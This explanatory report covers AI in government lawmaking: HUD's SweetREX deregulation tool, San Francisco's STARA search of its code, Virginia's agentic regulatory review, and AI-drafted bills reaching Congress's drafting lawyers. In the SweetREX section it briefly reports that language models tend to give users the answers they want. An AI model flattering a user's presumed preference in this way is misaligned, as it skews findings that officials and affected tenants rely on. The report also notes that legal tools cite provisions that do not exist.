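The form's default is narrower than a default in a statute because it applies only to the deletion plan. If a reviewer ignores a row, the section presumably stays on the deletion list, but it remains law until HUD publishes a final rule. The procedure chosen later sets the default for the law itself.

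### Nine grounds for deletion

The instructions give nine criteria drawn from the Supreme Court decision *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and from Executive Order 14219, one of Trump's deregulation orders.

| Criterion | The regulation is a candidate for deletion if it... | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Legal |
| 2 | raises serious constitutional concerns or may exceed federal power | Legal |
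| 3 | rests on an unlawful delegation of legislative power | Legal |
| 4 | addresses a major social, political or economic issue without clear authorisation | Legal |
| 5 | imposes significant private costs that appear to outweigh the public benefits | Policy |
| 6 | unjustifiably impedes innovation, economic development or similar interests | Policy |
| 7 | places undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprises | Policy |
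| 8 | only restates the statute | Drafting |
| 9 | explicitly classifies people by race or treats them differently by race, whatever the intent | Textual, then legal |

The first four criteria concern what the law already is. Lawyers may disagree about it, but they argue from statutes and precedents, and a court can settle the disagreement. Criteria 5 to 7 concern what the law ought to be and, according to the instructions, rest on "high-level policy" considerations. Putting all nine in one list makes it easy to mistake a policy preference for a finding of law.

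A rule might require landlords to inspect older apartments for lead paint at a cost of $300 each (an invented figure). To apply criterion 5, someone has to know how many children the inspections protect and decide what that protection is worth. The slide on the model's inputs lists only legal texts. According to another slide, the drafts will include "basic economic impact", with a more complex analysis to follow in a month or so, but that comes after the tool has recommended what to delete. Any judgement about whether the inspections are worth $300 each would therefore come mostly from what the model learned in training, and the reviewer would have no calculation to check.

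Software should be good at applying criterion 8, which involves comparing two texts, but a rule that restates a statute can still be useful to a tenant who would never look up the statute. For criterion 9, a search can easily find the word "race", but a rule may mention race in order to detect discrimination, and deciding whether such a rule is lawful takes more than a search.

How strict the tool is depends on its prompt, the written instructions given to the model. According to one slide, the prompt has more than 8,000 words. Another slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". HUD withheld the contents of both slides. A stricter prompt flags more unlawful rules but also many more sound ones.

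FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a person familiar with the records who worries that language models tend to give users the answer they want. If the prompt implies that the answer should be deregulation, the findings will be biased toward it before any official sees them. The form's default would then add to that bias.

### From the deletion list to a final rule

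HUD normally has to repeal a regulation the same way it would make one, through notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It explains its decision and answers the significant objections in a preamble to the final rule.

Agencies can also use quicker routes. Under a direct final rule, the agency publishes the repeal without proposing it first, and it takes effect on a set date unless someone sends a significant adverse comment. SweetREX's instructions recommend this for obsolete provisions and routine corrections. An interim final rule takes effect at once and the agency accepts comments afterwards. The instructions reserve it for urgent needs. The reviewer recommends a route and the lawyers decide.

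If nobody comments on a proposal to delete a regulation, HUD still has to issue a final rule, but if nobody comments on a direct final rule, the deletion takes effect. A direct final rule is sensible for deleting a form that refers to a programme Congress closed in 1994. It suits the ethics section badly, because that section protects taxpayers and tenants, few of whom will be watching for the notice.

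Once the lawyers upload the spreadsheet, the software returns the regulation with its deletions marked, along with drafts of a proposed rule and a direct final rule. It always drafts both because the extra effort is minimal. Agencies often publish the two together anyway, so that they can continue with the proposed rule if someone objects to the direct final rule.

The reviewer's explanation goes into these drafts. If she wrote that employees "already have general conflict-of-interest rules", the model may expand that into two fluent pages on why the apartment ban is unnecessary. Nobody at HUD will have thought of most of those reasons before the model wrote them, although a lawyer may agree after reading them. The lawyers edit the text and send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important regulations before publication.

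After the comment period, the software groups similar comments and summarises the arguments. The legal team can regroup the comments, and the software then updates the summaries. The team then selects the arguments it believes should be in the final rule. The software drafts that rule and emails it "within a few minutes". In at least some versions of the plan, the software finally updates HUD's earlier notifications to match the new rules.

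Grouping letters saves time and loses little when 3,000 people send the same one. But suppose a former HUD investigator also writes in to say that the general rules don't cover an apartment in a spouse's name if the subsidy goes to the tenant, a claim HUD's lawyers would have to check. The software could easily put her letter in a group called "wants to keep strong ethics rules", whose summary omits the loophole. The team would then weigh the arguments without seeing the most important one.

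### Checking the claim of a 93% saving

A slide claims that the tool saves 93% of the time and increases output 15-fold. Its text gives these average hours for each section of a regulation:

| Task | Legal staff | With SweetREX |
|---|---|---|
| Research what the statute requires and select what to keep | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer 100,000 or more comments | 10 | 0.2 |
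| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

These totals don't match the headline. Going from 30 hours to 1.2 saves 96% of the time and increases output 25-fold. FedScoop instead reports 36 hours and 2.4, which give a saving of 93.3% and an increase of exactly 15-fold. The 36-hour figure also matches the July slides, which estimate 3.6 million hours of human work for 100,000 regulations.

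The two zeros in the first row probably explain the gap. If research took 6 hours by hand and 1.2 with the tool, the totals would be 36 and 2.4. FedScoop describes those totals as the time for reviewing comments, but the slide lists only 10 hours by hand and 0.2 with the tool for that task. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) says the program could process over 100,000 comments in less than half an hour, which is consistent with 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

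The 93% figure is calculated correctly, but nobody has explained where the numbers behind it came from. Ten hours for 100,000 comments is about a third of a second each, which is too short for a person to read one. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the baseline was "wildly incorrect" and that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue fairly quickly.

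A baseline that is too low understates the tool's savings, because the more hours people now spend, the more there are to save. The larger problem is the estimate of hours spent with the tool. Twelve minutes may be enough for a computer to sort the comments, but not for a person to check the sorting. If a lawyer spent 6 hours checking the comment groups and 4 hours on each of the two drafts, and the research still took 1.2 hours, the total would be 15.2 hours, a saving of 58% on the 36-hour baseline. That would still be a big improvement. Both the 58% and, as far as anyone can tell, the 93% are guesses.

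The slide also gives hours per section, though one notice can repeal many sections. If staff spend 200 hours on a notice that removes 50 obsolete sections, that is 4 hours per section without AI. Bundling works well for sections that nobody would miss, but for contested ones it would cause the same problem as San Francisco's 362-page ordinance, which several supervisors said they couldn't follow.

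### The case for using it

The slides say repeatedly that program staff control "every decision" and that lawyers review and edit. The tool would take over research and drafting and free both groups for "high-value work". A HUD spokesperson told the Post that the aim was to add to staff's judgement and expertise, not replace them. James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief attorney, called AI a logical way to make progress within one presidential term.

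This argument has some merit. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) finds that the number of words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024. The count does not distinguish useful requirements, such as fire exits, from pointless forms, but nobody is going to reread all those regulations by hand. A spreadsheet that puts each section beside its statute, with a stated reason and a named reviewer, would improve on most retrospective reviews, if the default and the unequal burdens were removed.

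Officials also told the Post that a shortage of staff to write the repeal notices was a big reason deregulation was slow. SweetREX automates that work, but the same shortage weakens the review, because the plan depends on lawyers to catch misread statutes. *DOGE* (2026), a chronology by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, reports that HUD's Office of General Counsel had lost 39% of its staff by June 2025, including many managing attorneys, and cites Bloomberg for the figure.

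Staff also have less control than the slides suggest. They can reject any recommendation, so the decision is formally theirs, but DOGE chose the criteria, the strictness and the default before staff opened the spreadsheet.

The promised benefits are even more doubtful. According to the July slides, deregulation would bring gains of $3.3 trillion a year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sees promise in using AI to remove old rules, says the estimate looks logically flawed. Spread over 100,000 regulations, it averages $33 million a year each, yet many deletions would save nothing. If a regulation only repeats a statute (criterion 8), people must still obey the statute after the regulation is deleted.

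### Which steps a court could fault

People harmed by a repeal can often challenge it in court, where the judge considers, among other things, whether the agency acted arbitrarily. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court threw out the repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency hadn't considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The Court held that repealing a rule requires more explanation than declining to make one. SweetREX's form, by contrast, has its longest explanation for the rules that stay.

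Using the tool only to find candidates for repeal seems legally safe. The Conference Board's *Can DOGE Use AI for Deregulation?*, a legal analysis from a business research group, describes this as the use most likely to survive a challenge, because agencies may sort regulations by any defined criteria. A bad search does little legal harm if officials then make their own judgments.

Legal misreadings are more dangerous, especially since *Loper Bright*. Before that decision in June 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Now they must decide for themselves what the statute means. DOGE reasonably treated the case as a reason to delete rules that stretch a statute, but the ruling applies equally when an agency says that a statute *doesn't* support a rule. If HUD repeals the ethics section because a model found no authority for it, a judge will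 interpret the statute independently, without special deference to the model's reading or HUD's.

*Loper Bright* also recognises that Congress can give an agency discretion, and the former Labor Department official told FedScoop that it does so only vaguely. The official doubted that a language model could make reasoned judgements about which statutes give discretion. That may underrate current models, which can set out the arguments on each side quite well. The column headed "Statutorily Required" is a more basic problem, because a rule that no statute requires can still be well within an agency's discretion.

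HUD could avoid the issue by defending a repeal as a policy choice. It would then need reasons and evidence about costs and benefits, which the tool doesn't collect when it recommends deletion. If HUD wrote in the preamble that "this rule burdens small landlords", but gave no figures and no answer to those who benefit from the rule, its justification would be easy to challenge.

Comment review is probably the weakest step. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. Software can help by filtering out fakes and duplicates. The Conference Board notes that when the federal communications regulator rewrote its internet rules in 2017, it received 7.5 million comments that it traced to a single fake-email generator, and that the law didn't require it to review them. Such filtering is much easier to defend than deciding which genuine comments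 matter. An agency that left that decision to an AI system might have to disclose its prompts, and might still be unable to explain why the system passed over a particular comment.

The instruction to select the arguments that "you believe should be in the Final Rule" adds to the risk. An agency may reject the investigator's point about the spouse's apartment, but it can't leave the point unanswered just because it would rather not discuss it. A reviewer who takes the instruction literally could leave out such a point, and a court could then send the rule back.

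According to the same analysis, judges have punished lawyers for filing briefs with invented cases and are likely to be similarly suspicious of an AI-drafted preamble that nobody has checked. The fault there would be the failure to check. If a lawyer verifies every citation and adopts the reasoning as the department's own, it is hard to see why a court would care whether AI wrote the first draft.

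If HUD used a direct final rule for an obviously controversial deletion, someone would object, and HUD would have to go back to an ordinary proposal or risk losing in court for having skipped the comment period. The Conference Board adds that these disputes also hurt businesses, because they don't know whether the old rule still binds them.

### What came of the plan

Nobody outside the government seems to know whether HUD rescinded any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. FedScoop's source said this isn't clear from the documents or from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. HUD didn't respond to FedScoop, and its public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool.

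The claim about 1,083 sections is also inconclusive. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that staff had used an AI tool to review hundreds, perhaps more than 1,000, lines of regulations. HUD's spokesperson said at the time that the department had not completed any decisions on using AI to cut regulations. The slides' claim and the spokesperson's statement could both be true if the slides counted choices in a spreadsheet as decisions.

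HUD has withdrawn some documents under the same policy. Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026) reports that the department announced the withdrawals in April 2026, after checking whether each document was prescribed by statute, was consistent with the law and reduced compliance burdens. The law firm's summary doesn't mention an AI tool. Guidance is also easier to withdraw than a regulation, because it generally doesn't need notice and comment. The evidence of AI use is clearer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where records confirm that the department used AI to repeal guidance, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*.

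DOGE had planned to delete far more, about 100,000 of roughly 200,000 federal regulations, by 20 January 2026. These "regulations" are probably sections, the unit the tool works in. Agencies were to finish their deletion lists by 1 September 2025. Starting from 1 July, they would have had to repeal nearly 500 regulations a day for 203 days. A White House spokesman said in July that no single plan had been approved.

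In May 2025 the Transportation Department said it had deleted 52 regulations, and in July the Labor Department announced plans to remove more than 60. Together these are about 0.1 per cent of the 100,000, though a department may count a regulation with many sections as one.

*Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*, from the White House budget office (OMB), covers the order that told agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. It lists completed actions and the present value of their costs or savings. An action can remove one paragraph or a hundred sections, so the number of actions doesn't show how close the government came to halving its rules.

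Counting deletions may be the wrong way to measure deregulation, because one repeal can save more than many others combined. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, told the Post that nearly all of the administration's cost savings through July 2025 came from repealing one rule, on what businesses must report about their owners. Without that repeal, regulatory costs would have risen by $1.1 billion.

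Agencies still had reasons to aim for large cuts. White House staff tracked how fast each agency was cutting, and an official spoke of pressure to move up "the leader board". SweetREX measures its deletions by word count, which can be very misleading. For example, exceptions take up much of the ethics section. Deleting them would count as a large amount of deregulation, but an employee who inherits an apartment with a subsidised tenant would then be breaking the rule.

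### The prompts that HUD withheld

HUD withheld more than 100 documents about how the DOGE team used AI to pick regulations to change or eliminate. Harper's *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* explains that HUD relied mainly on FOIA's Exemption 5, which lets agencies protect frank internal discussion before a decision, and said that the exemption covers AI prompts and "deliberative AI input". WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* describes this as a privilege that doesn't exist.

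HUD's position has some merit for officials who try out ideas on a chatbot. This is similar to writing a rough memo to a colleague, and they might be less candid if they expected what they wrote to be published. The SweetREX prompt is closer to a policy than to a memo, because it is a standing instruction that the tool applies to one regulation after another. Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, fears that if prompts are exempt, agencies can hide any policy that involved an algorithm.

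Democracy Forward has sued for more records. In their *Answer* (2026), filed on 30 January, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), HUD and two other agencies admit that they hadn't ruled on the group's 2025 requests when it sued, but deny withholding anything improperly. Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announces another suit, against HUD and the State Department.

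A court challenge to an actual repeal might reveal the prompts sooner. If HUD had to show a judge how it decided which comments were significant, it could struggle to defend the tool's work while keeping the prompts secret.

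## Searches for obsolete rules in San Francisco and Virginia

San Francisco's city attorney and Virginia's governor announced, five weeks apart in 2025, that they were using AI to cut back existing law. San Francisco searched its laws only for passages that require a department to write a report. Virginia searched all the regulations of its executive agencies for anything the state could cut or simplify. A lawyer can check whether a passage requires a report by reading it, but it is much harder to measure how often a tool correctly identifies regulations that are too complex, because that is partly a matter of opinion.

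The San Francisco project began when one department asked for help finding which of its own reports were outdated or duplicated, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants that used AI to help write its case study. The City Attorney's Office was already working with Stanford University's RegLab, a research group unrelated to the UAE scheme of the same name, and extended the search to the whole city government. The municipal code and the Board of Supervisors' resolutions together contain nearly 16 million words.

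### How STARA searches a code

A clause of a law often makes no sense alone. In an invented example, the item "(c) the number of complaints received" imposes a requirement only when read with the opening of its list, "By 1 March each year, the Director shall report to the Board on". RegLab designed its Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to handle such clauses. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

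1. Split. The program divides the code into its smallest numbered units, then merges or splits them into chunks of about 1,000 words. In the researchers' trials, chunks under 100 words often lacked context, and those over 2,000 were too complex for the model.
2. Add context. Each chunk gets a heading that shows its place in the code, the definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and any later text that changes its meaning. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code, for instance, defines terms for all of Chapter 41, so the program attaches those definitions throughout the chapter.
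3. Define the target. The user describes what counts as a match and can add examples. An LLM turns this into a detailed set of criteria.
4. Filter. A broad keyword search can discard passages that are clearly irrelevant. It saves computing time, and a user who wants to be thorough can skip it.
5. Classify. An LLM compares each remaining chunk with the criteria, labels it relevant or irrelevant, and gives a reason. It also extracts any details the user wants. The researchers used Llama 3.3, a model from Meta.

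A person then checks the resulting list. STARA doesn't merge duplicates, so a report that three sections mention can appear three times.

### False alarms and misses

A search can go wrong by flagging a passage that isn't a reporting duty (a false alarm) or by passing over one that is (a miss). Precision is the share of flagged passages that are correct. Recall is the share of real duties that the search finds. It is easy to get a perfect score on one of them by giving up on the other. Suppose a code has 10,000 passages, of which 500 require a report:

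| Search | Passages flagged | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10,000 | 9,500 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| Flags only the most obvious | 50 | 0 | 450 | 100% | 10% |
| Careful search | 520 | 30 | 10 | 94% | 98% |

The search that flags only obvious cases gives the lawyers a short, accurate list but omits nine tenths of the duties, while the one that flags everything leaves them with the whole code to read.

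Whether false alarms or misses matter more depends on what happens to a flagged passage. In San Francisco, a lawyer read it, so a false alarm took up a few minutes of her time, but nobody would look at a duty that the search had missed. Surani and colleagues therefore care more about recall than precision.

If a flag is a recommendation to repeal, false alarms are usually worse. A miss leaves an old rule in force, as it was before the search. A false alarm can remove a rule that people rely on, and restoring it takes a new vote or a new rulemaking. Suppose repealing a useless rule saves $2,000 a year, while repealing a useful one does $50,000 of harm a year. A tool that is right about 94% of the rules it calls useless sounds accurate, but repealing everything it flags would lose an average of $1,120 per rule:

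0.94 × $2,000 − 0.06 × $50,000 = −$1,120.

With 98% precision, the same policy gains $960 per rule. But if reviewers catch nine in ten false alarms, even the tool with 94% precision gains $1,580, before counting the cost of the review. On these figures, careful reviewers are worth more than a more precise tool. SweetREX's default of deletion is therefore risky, because it makes catching a false alarm more work than letting it through.

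A repeal can still fail because the search missed a section. If two sections require the same report and the search finds only one, staff will have to keep writing the report after that section is repealed.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three searches for which people had already compiled lists:

| Search | Items already known | New items | Precision | Recall |
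|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that federal bodies owe Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The researchers measured STARA's recall by checking how many items on the existing lists it also found, after removing items that didn't belong there. This assumes that STARA doesn't overlook the same things as the people who made the lists. If both miss a duty because it is worded "apprise the Board" instead of "report to the Board", the omission doesn't lower measured recall. The researchers acknowledge that keyword filters, which both STARA and people use, could cause such shared misses.

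To measure precision, the researchers read 50 randomly chosen results from each search. Three mistakes in 50 gives a precision of 94%, but with a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 83% and 99%. If 6% of the 144 commissions are wrong, the roughly nine mistakes must all be among the 33 newly found ones, because the city already knew that the other 111 existed. A lawyer should therefore check the new finds first.

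The added context helped mainly by reducing false alarms. On federal crimes, precision was 58% when the model received the plain text and 76% with better instructions. It rose to 96% when the model also received the beginnings and ends of divided sentences, and to 98% with headings, definitions and cross-references. Recall was at least 98% in all four versions. The researchers suspect that a model can easily find provisions that look like crimes but has trouble telling actual crimes from civil penalties.

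General research tools did far worse on the same task. Google's Deep Research found 14% of the known crimes and OpenAI's found 4%. A specialised product from the legal publisher Westlaw found 7% and cited 121 provisions that don't exist. These products were designed to gather and summarise some relevant documents, which is the wrong approach when the user needs every match. They date from early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

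Human searchers also miss commissions. In about two hours, one city employee found 21 of the 35 known commissions in the Administrative Code, and another found 30. STARA searched the whole municipal code and 15,833 resolutions in 20 minutes, using 86 cents of computing. The researchers estimated that doing this by hand would cost about $3,000.

None of these tests covered reporting duties in San Francisco's code. Similar accuracy seems likely there, since the tests did cover reporting duties in the federal code and commissions in San Francisco's. Assuming similar accuracy for a search across many codes would be riskier. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) points out that STARA's results came from one code at a time and that nobody had assessed it on a survey of all fifty states.

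### What the departments said about 528 reports

STARA found 528 reporting duties, more than double the number in 2000. The city could amend 488 of them by ordinance. The other 40 were in the City Charter, came from voter-approved measures, or were already gone or under revision. These figures come from *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025).

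Lawyers in the office checked every result by hand, according to Apolitical, and then asked the departments about the reports. The departments could say that they no longer produced a report, that it could go into their budget or annual report, or that it was no longer useful. On this basis, the office proposed to delete 140 duties and modify 34, for example by making a report less frequent, and left the other 314 unchanged. Many of those tracked spending or bond money, and some were recent or already had an end date.

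Some deletions were easy to justify. Public Works had to report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. Another provision, more than 80 years old, required quarterly reports from the Redevelopment Agency, which closed in 2012. Board president Rafael Mandelman, who sponsored the ordinance, argued that even ignored requirements do some harm, because staff who don't write the reports are technically breaking the law.

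The departments had a stake in the answer, however, because they have to write the reports, while the benefit goes to supervisors, residents and journalists who want to know what the departments are doing. Even a department that honestly believes nobody reads its report on complaints may be the wrong body to ask whether the report is useful.

The search also saved less time overall than the 20-minute scan for commissions suggests. Apolitical's case study estimates that everything after the scan for reports, from checking results to writing the proposal, took about as long as it would have without AI. The city attorney announced the ordinance on 5 June 2025, and the board adopted it more than 13 months later.

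Some obsolete requirements remain in law even though Congress doesn't need AI to find them. The Federal Reserve must send Congress an annual report on the circulation of $1 coins. Production of the coins for circulation stopped in 2012, and Surani and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve has recommended ending the report ever since.

### What the supervisors changed

When the 362-page ordinance reached the supervisors, its title listed more than a hundred subjects. Mission Local reported that Angela Calvillo, the board's clerk, told a committee in June 2026 that the official summary left out some of the changes. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand the bill. A different AI system had helped to find the provisions it addressed.

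Melgar noticed an item on equal-pay reports and asked if the city still needed to track whether women earn the same as men. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the supervisors removed the item from the bill because the board had already abolished that report through a separate ordinance in 2025. They also corrected a transport provision that another ordinance had made outdated. The draft had gone out of date while it waited for a vote. Since a scan is cheap, the city could have run another one a week before the meeting.

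On 14 July all eleven supervisors voted for amendments that restored twice-yearly reports on sexual harassment complaints and updates on how many small businesses the city's case managers serve. The amendments also kept the requirement that the police and the district attorney share domestic violence data with the Department on the Status of Women. STARA had correctly identified all of these as reporting duties, but the supervisors thought people had been wrong to judge that the city could do without them.

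The most disputed change stayed in the ordinance. It reduced audits of the city's use of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, as Mission Local reported. Supervisor Jackie Fielder called the frequency crucial to civil liberties. A yearly audit that someone still wants is very different from a report on newspaper racks that no longer exist, but the bill covered both, so nobody could vote for one change without the other. Melgar agreed with the substance of the changes but voted no because of the process. Calvillo said she would send overly complex bills back to the city attorney to be broken into "bite-sized ordinances".

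Seven supervisors approved the amended ordinance that day and again at the final vote on 21 July. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the ordinance eliminated about 140 reports. That matches the number in the original 2025 proposal, so the true figure may be slightly lower after the amendments.

### Virginia's order

On 11 July 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia signed Executive Order 51, which set up a review of the state's regulations and guidance documents using AI. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) calls it the first statewide regulatory review to use "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The tool looks for conflicts with statute, redundancies, and complex or unclear language, according to PYMNTS's *Virginia Becomes First State to Use Agentic AI for Regulatory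 Streamlining*.

Without AI, Virginia agencies had reduced or streamlined 26.8% of the state's regulatory requirements by July 2025, passing Youngkin's earlier goal of a quarter. Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to 'supercharge' streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025) reported that the state claimed savings of more than $1.2 billion a year. An adviser to the AI supplier told Reason that staff had gone "line by line through the regulatory code". These results therefore don't measure how well the AI works, but they do show that a determined state can manage a large retrospective review by hand.

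The supplier is Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded in 2025 by three Ivy League graduates. Its platform collects statutes, regulations and court decisions, answers legal questions and drafts new text with citations. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Youngkin required all state agencies to use the platform, aiming to cut regulation by a third.

How much agencies had to cut depends heavily on whether the third refers to the original total or to what remained. For every 1,000 requirements that existed before the first campaign, agencies had already dealt with 268, leaving 732. If the third is of the original total and includes those earlier cuts, they needed only another 65, or 9% of what was left. If it is a third of the remaining requirements, they needed 244. "Streamlining" adds to the uncertainty, because simplifying a requirement and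 abolishing it can both count towards the total.

The order also directs agencies to use AI to determine how far statutes authorise their regulations. This is a better question than the one SweetREX was used to answer, which was whether a statute *requires* the rule. Vulcan's description of its product in Reason, "an administrative lawyer in a box", fits this task fairly well. The company also calls the tool neutral, which is plausible when it looks up the statute behind a regulation, but less so when it labels a safety rule too complex, because someone has to choose how much complexity the safety is worth.

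Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin as governor in January 2026, six months after he signed the order. Since the pilot rested on an executive order, a new governor could end it or keep it without the legislature. San Francisco's changes are in an ordinance, which a new mayor can't repeal alone. To judge what the pilot achieved, Virginians would need to know how many rules the tool flagged, how many of those findings agencies rejected, and how many repeals took effect.

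### The two searches compared

| | San Francisco | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Narrow: which provisions require a report? | Open: which rules lack authority, repeat others or are too complex? |
| Numerical target | None | Cut regulation by a third |
| Method | Published, with accuracy tests | Private, apart from the supplier's descriptions |
| Who reviews the findings | City lawyers, then the departments that write the reports | The agencies responsible for the rules |
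| Who votes | Eleven elected supervisors, at two meetings | No legislature; generally the agency or board that issued the rule decides |

Virginia's target is the difference most likely to cause bad repeals, because the state set it before going through the rules. A third is a plausible amount to cut, since San Francisco proposed deleting 29% of its amendable reports without any target, but San Francisco arrived at that figure after going through its list. Suppose an agency must cut 100 of its 300 requirements, but only 60 are useless. It will have to cut 40 rules that do some good, and it can justify those cuts with a tool that can describe almost any rule as complex.

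This is harder for outsiders to notice when the method is private. Anyone who doubts STARA can read how it works and what errors it made, and researchers can ask to use it. Vulcan didn't respond to McQue's questions. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told her that policymakers may be "seduced" by the speed and polish of AI answers, which tend not to show how uncertain they are. Publishing error rates would help show that uncertainty. Vulcan could measure them without revealing its code by having independent lawyers check a random sample of its findings, as the Stanford researchers did with 50 results per search.

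Virginia agencies reviewing rules they wrote will often want to keep them, which offsets some of the pressure from the target, while San Francisco's departments had no such attachment to reports about themselves. The people who use those reports mostly had their say at the end, through supervisors who had two weeks to find items worth saving. Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that "everyone but the public" had been able to weigh in. STARA can extract details from each provision it finds, including the report's intended recipient, so the city attorney could have sent each recipient a short list much earlier and asked which reports they read.

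## AI-drafted bills in the US Congress and AI error checks in Estonia

San Francisco and Virginia used AI to search their existing laws. In the US Congress, staff and outside groups also use it to draft new ones. In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that the lawyers who have to check these drafts couldn't keep up. In Estonia, by contrast, an AI tool built by a member of the public flagged a mistake that people had made in a tax law.

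### Who sends AI text to the drafting lawyers

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into bills. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) told a House subcommittee that his office had prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, nearly three times as many as members introduced, plus 21,484 amendments. The office had 68 attorneys then, so each prepared about three documents every two working days on average.

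Congressional staff and outside groups both use AI to draft legislative text. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* recounts that, according to one of Dahlkamp's sources, people outside Congress go to Claude or ChatGPT for "the legislative language itself". A charity that once sent a one-page description of an idea can now send forty pages that look like a statute.

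The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) included bill drafting in a December 2023 list of AI uses, but only for correcting grammar, refining drafts and summarising. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff in AI, testified in March 2026 that staff were unsure what the House permits.

### Interviews in place of a count

The most quoted claim is that the office spends more time fixing AI drafts than it would need to write the bills from scratch. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, attributes it to one anonymous person who has advised the office on the technology. Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, and four staffers told him that AI use was becoming routine in the House. These people would probably notice a real problem, but their accounts don't establish how many requests contain AI text or how many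 hours the lawyers lose. According to Stan, nobody has shown that AI alone wrote a bill that reached a vote.

Gizmodo supports the story with a 72% rise in requests to the office in 2025. The figure is limited evidence because Burke compared only the first 60 days of the Congress that began that year with the same period two years earlier, and he didn't attribute the increase to AI. Stan cites a much lower growth figure, 5.7%, alongside it. The number of bills was also rising before ChatGPT came out. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 10,564 in the 2023–24 Congress, and almost four fifths of that increase had happened by the end of 2022, about a month after the release.

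The office could settle much of this by asking every client whether AI wrote the text and logging the hours each request takes.

### A credit, a deduction or a grant

Dahlkamp's sources described small mistakes. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists incorrect citations of earlier statutes, which LLMs produce because they learn the form of a citation more easily than the facts. It also lists definitions of "state" that cover only the fifty states and so would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, gave the example of money that could be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant".

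Suppose a member wants to help people who spend $2,000 on a wheelchair ramp, and her aide asks a chatbot for a bill giving them "$2,000 of tax relief". One word in the bill then decides who gets what. (The households are invented.)

| The bill gives a $2,000... | Household that owes no income tax | Household in the 12% bracket that owes $1,500 | Household in the 35% bracket that owes $90,000 | Cost for 100,000 households of each kind |
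|---|---|---|---|---|
| deduction | $0 | $240 | $700 | $94 million |
| credit | $0 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $350 million |
| grant | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $600 million |

A deduction reduces the income on which a household pays tax, so it is worth most to the rich. The credit in this bill reduces the tax itself, but not below zero. If the credit were "refundable", the Treasury would pay the household any unused amount, and the credit would work like the grant. An exclusion leaves certain income out of the calculation, so it would do nothing for a household that paid for the ramp from its savings.

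No program can find the mistake in the ramp bill from its text alone, because all three versions would be valid law. Someone has to ask the member whether a disabled person who owes no tax should get anything.

### Why repair can take longer than drafting

Congress used to ask such questions before drafting a bill. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main tax drafter in the House for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before he wrote any text. That order broke down in the mid-1990s, long before LLMs, when the House tax committee began to require bill text before members met to debate and amend a proposal, so the wording could come before the decisions. Someone who uses a chatbot to go straight from an idea to a bill skips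 most of the discussion that remained.

When the lawyer receives the ramp bill, she still must have that conversation. Say starting from scratch takes her one hour of questions and three hours of writing. With the AI draft, she spends two hours reading it and tracing its citations, then the same hour on questions. The draft saves her time only if she can rewrite it in less than an hour. She might manage that if "credit" is right, but probably not if the aide wanted a grant, because a grant needs an agency to pay it, an application process and an appropriation.

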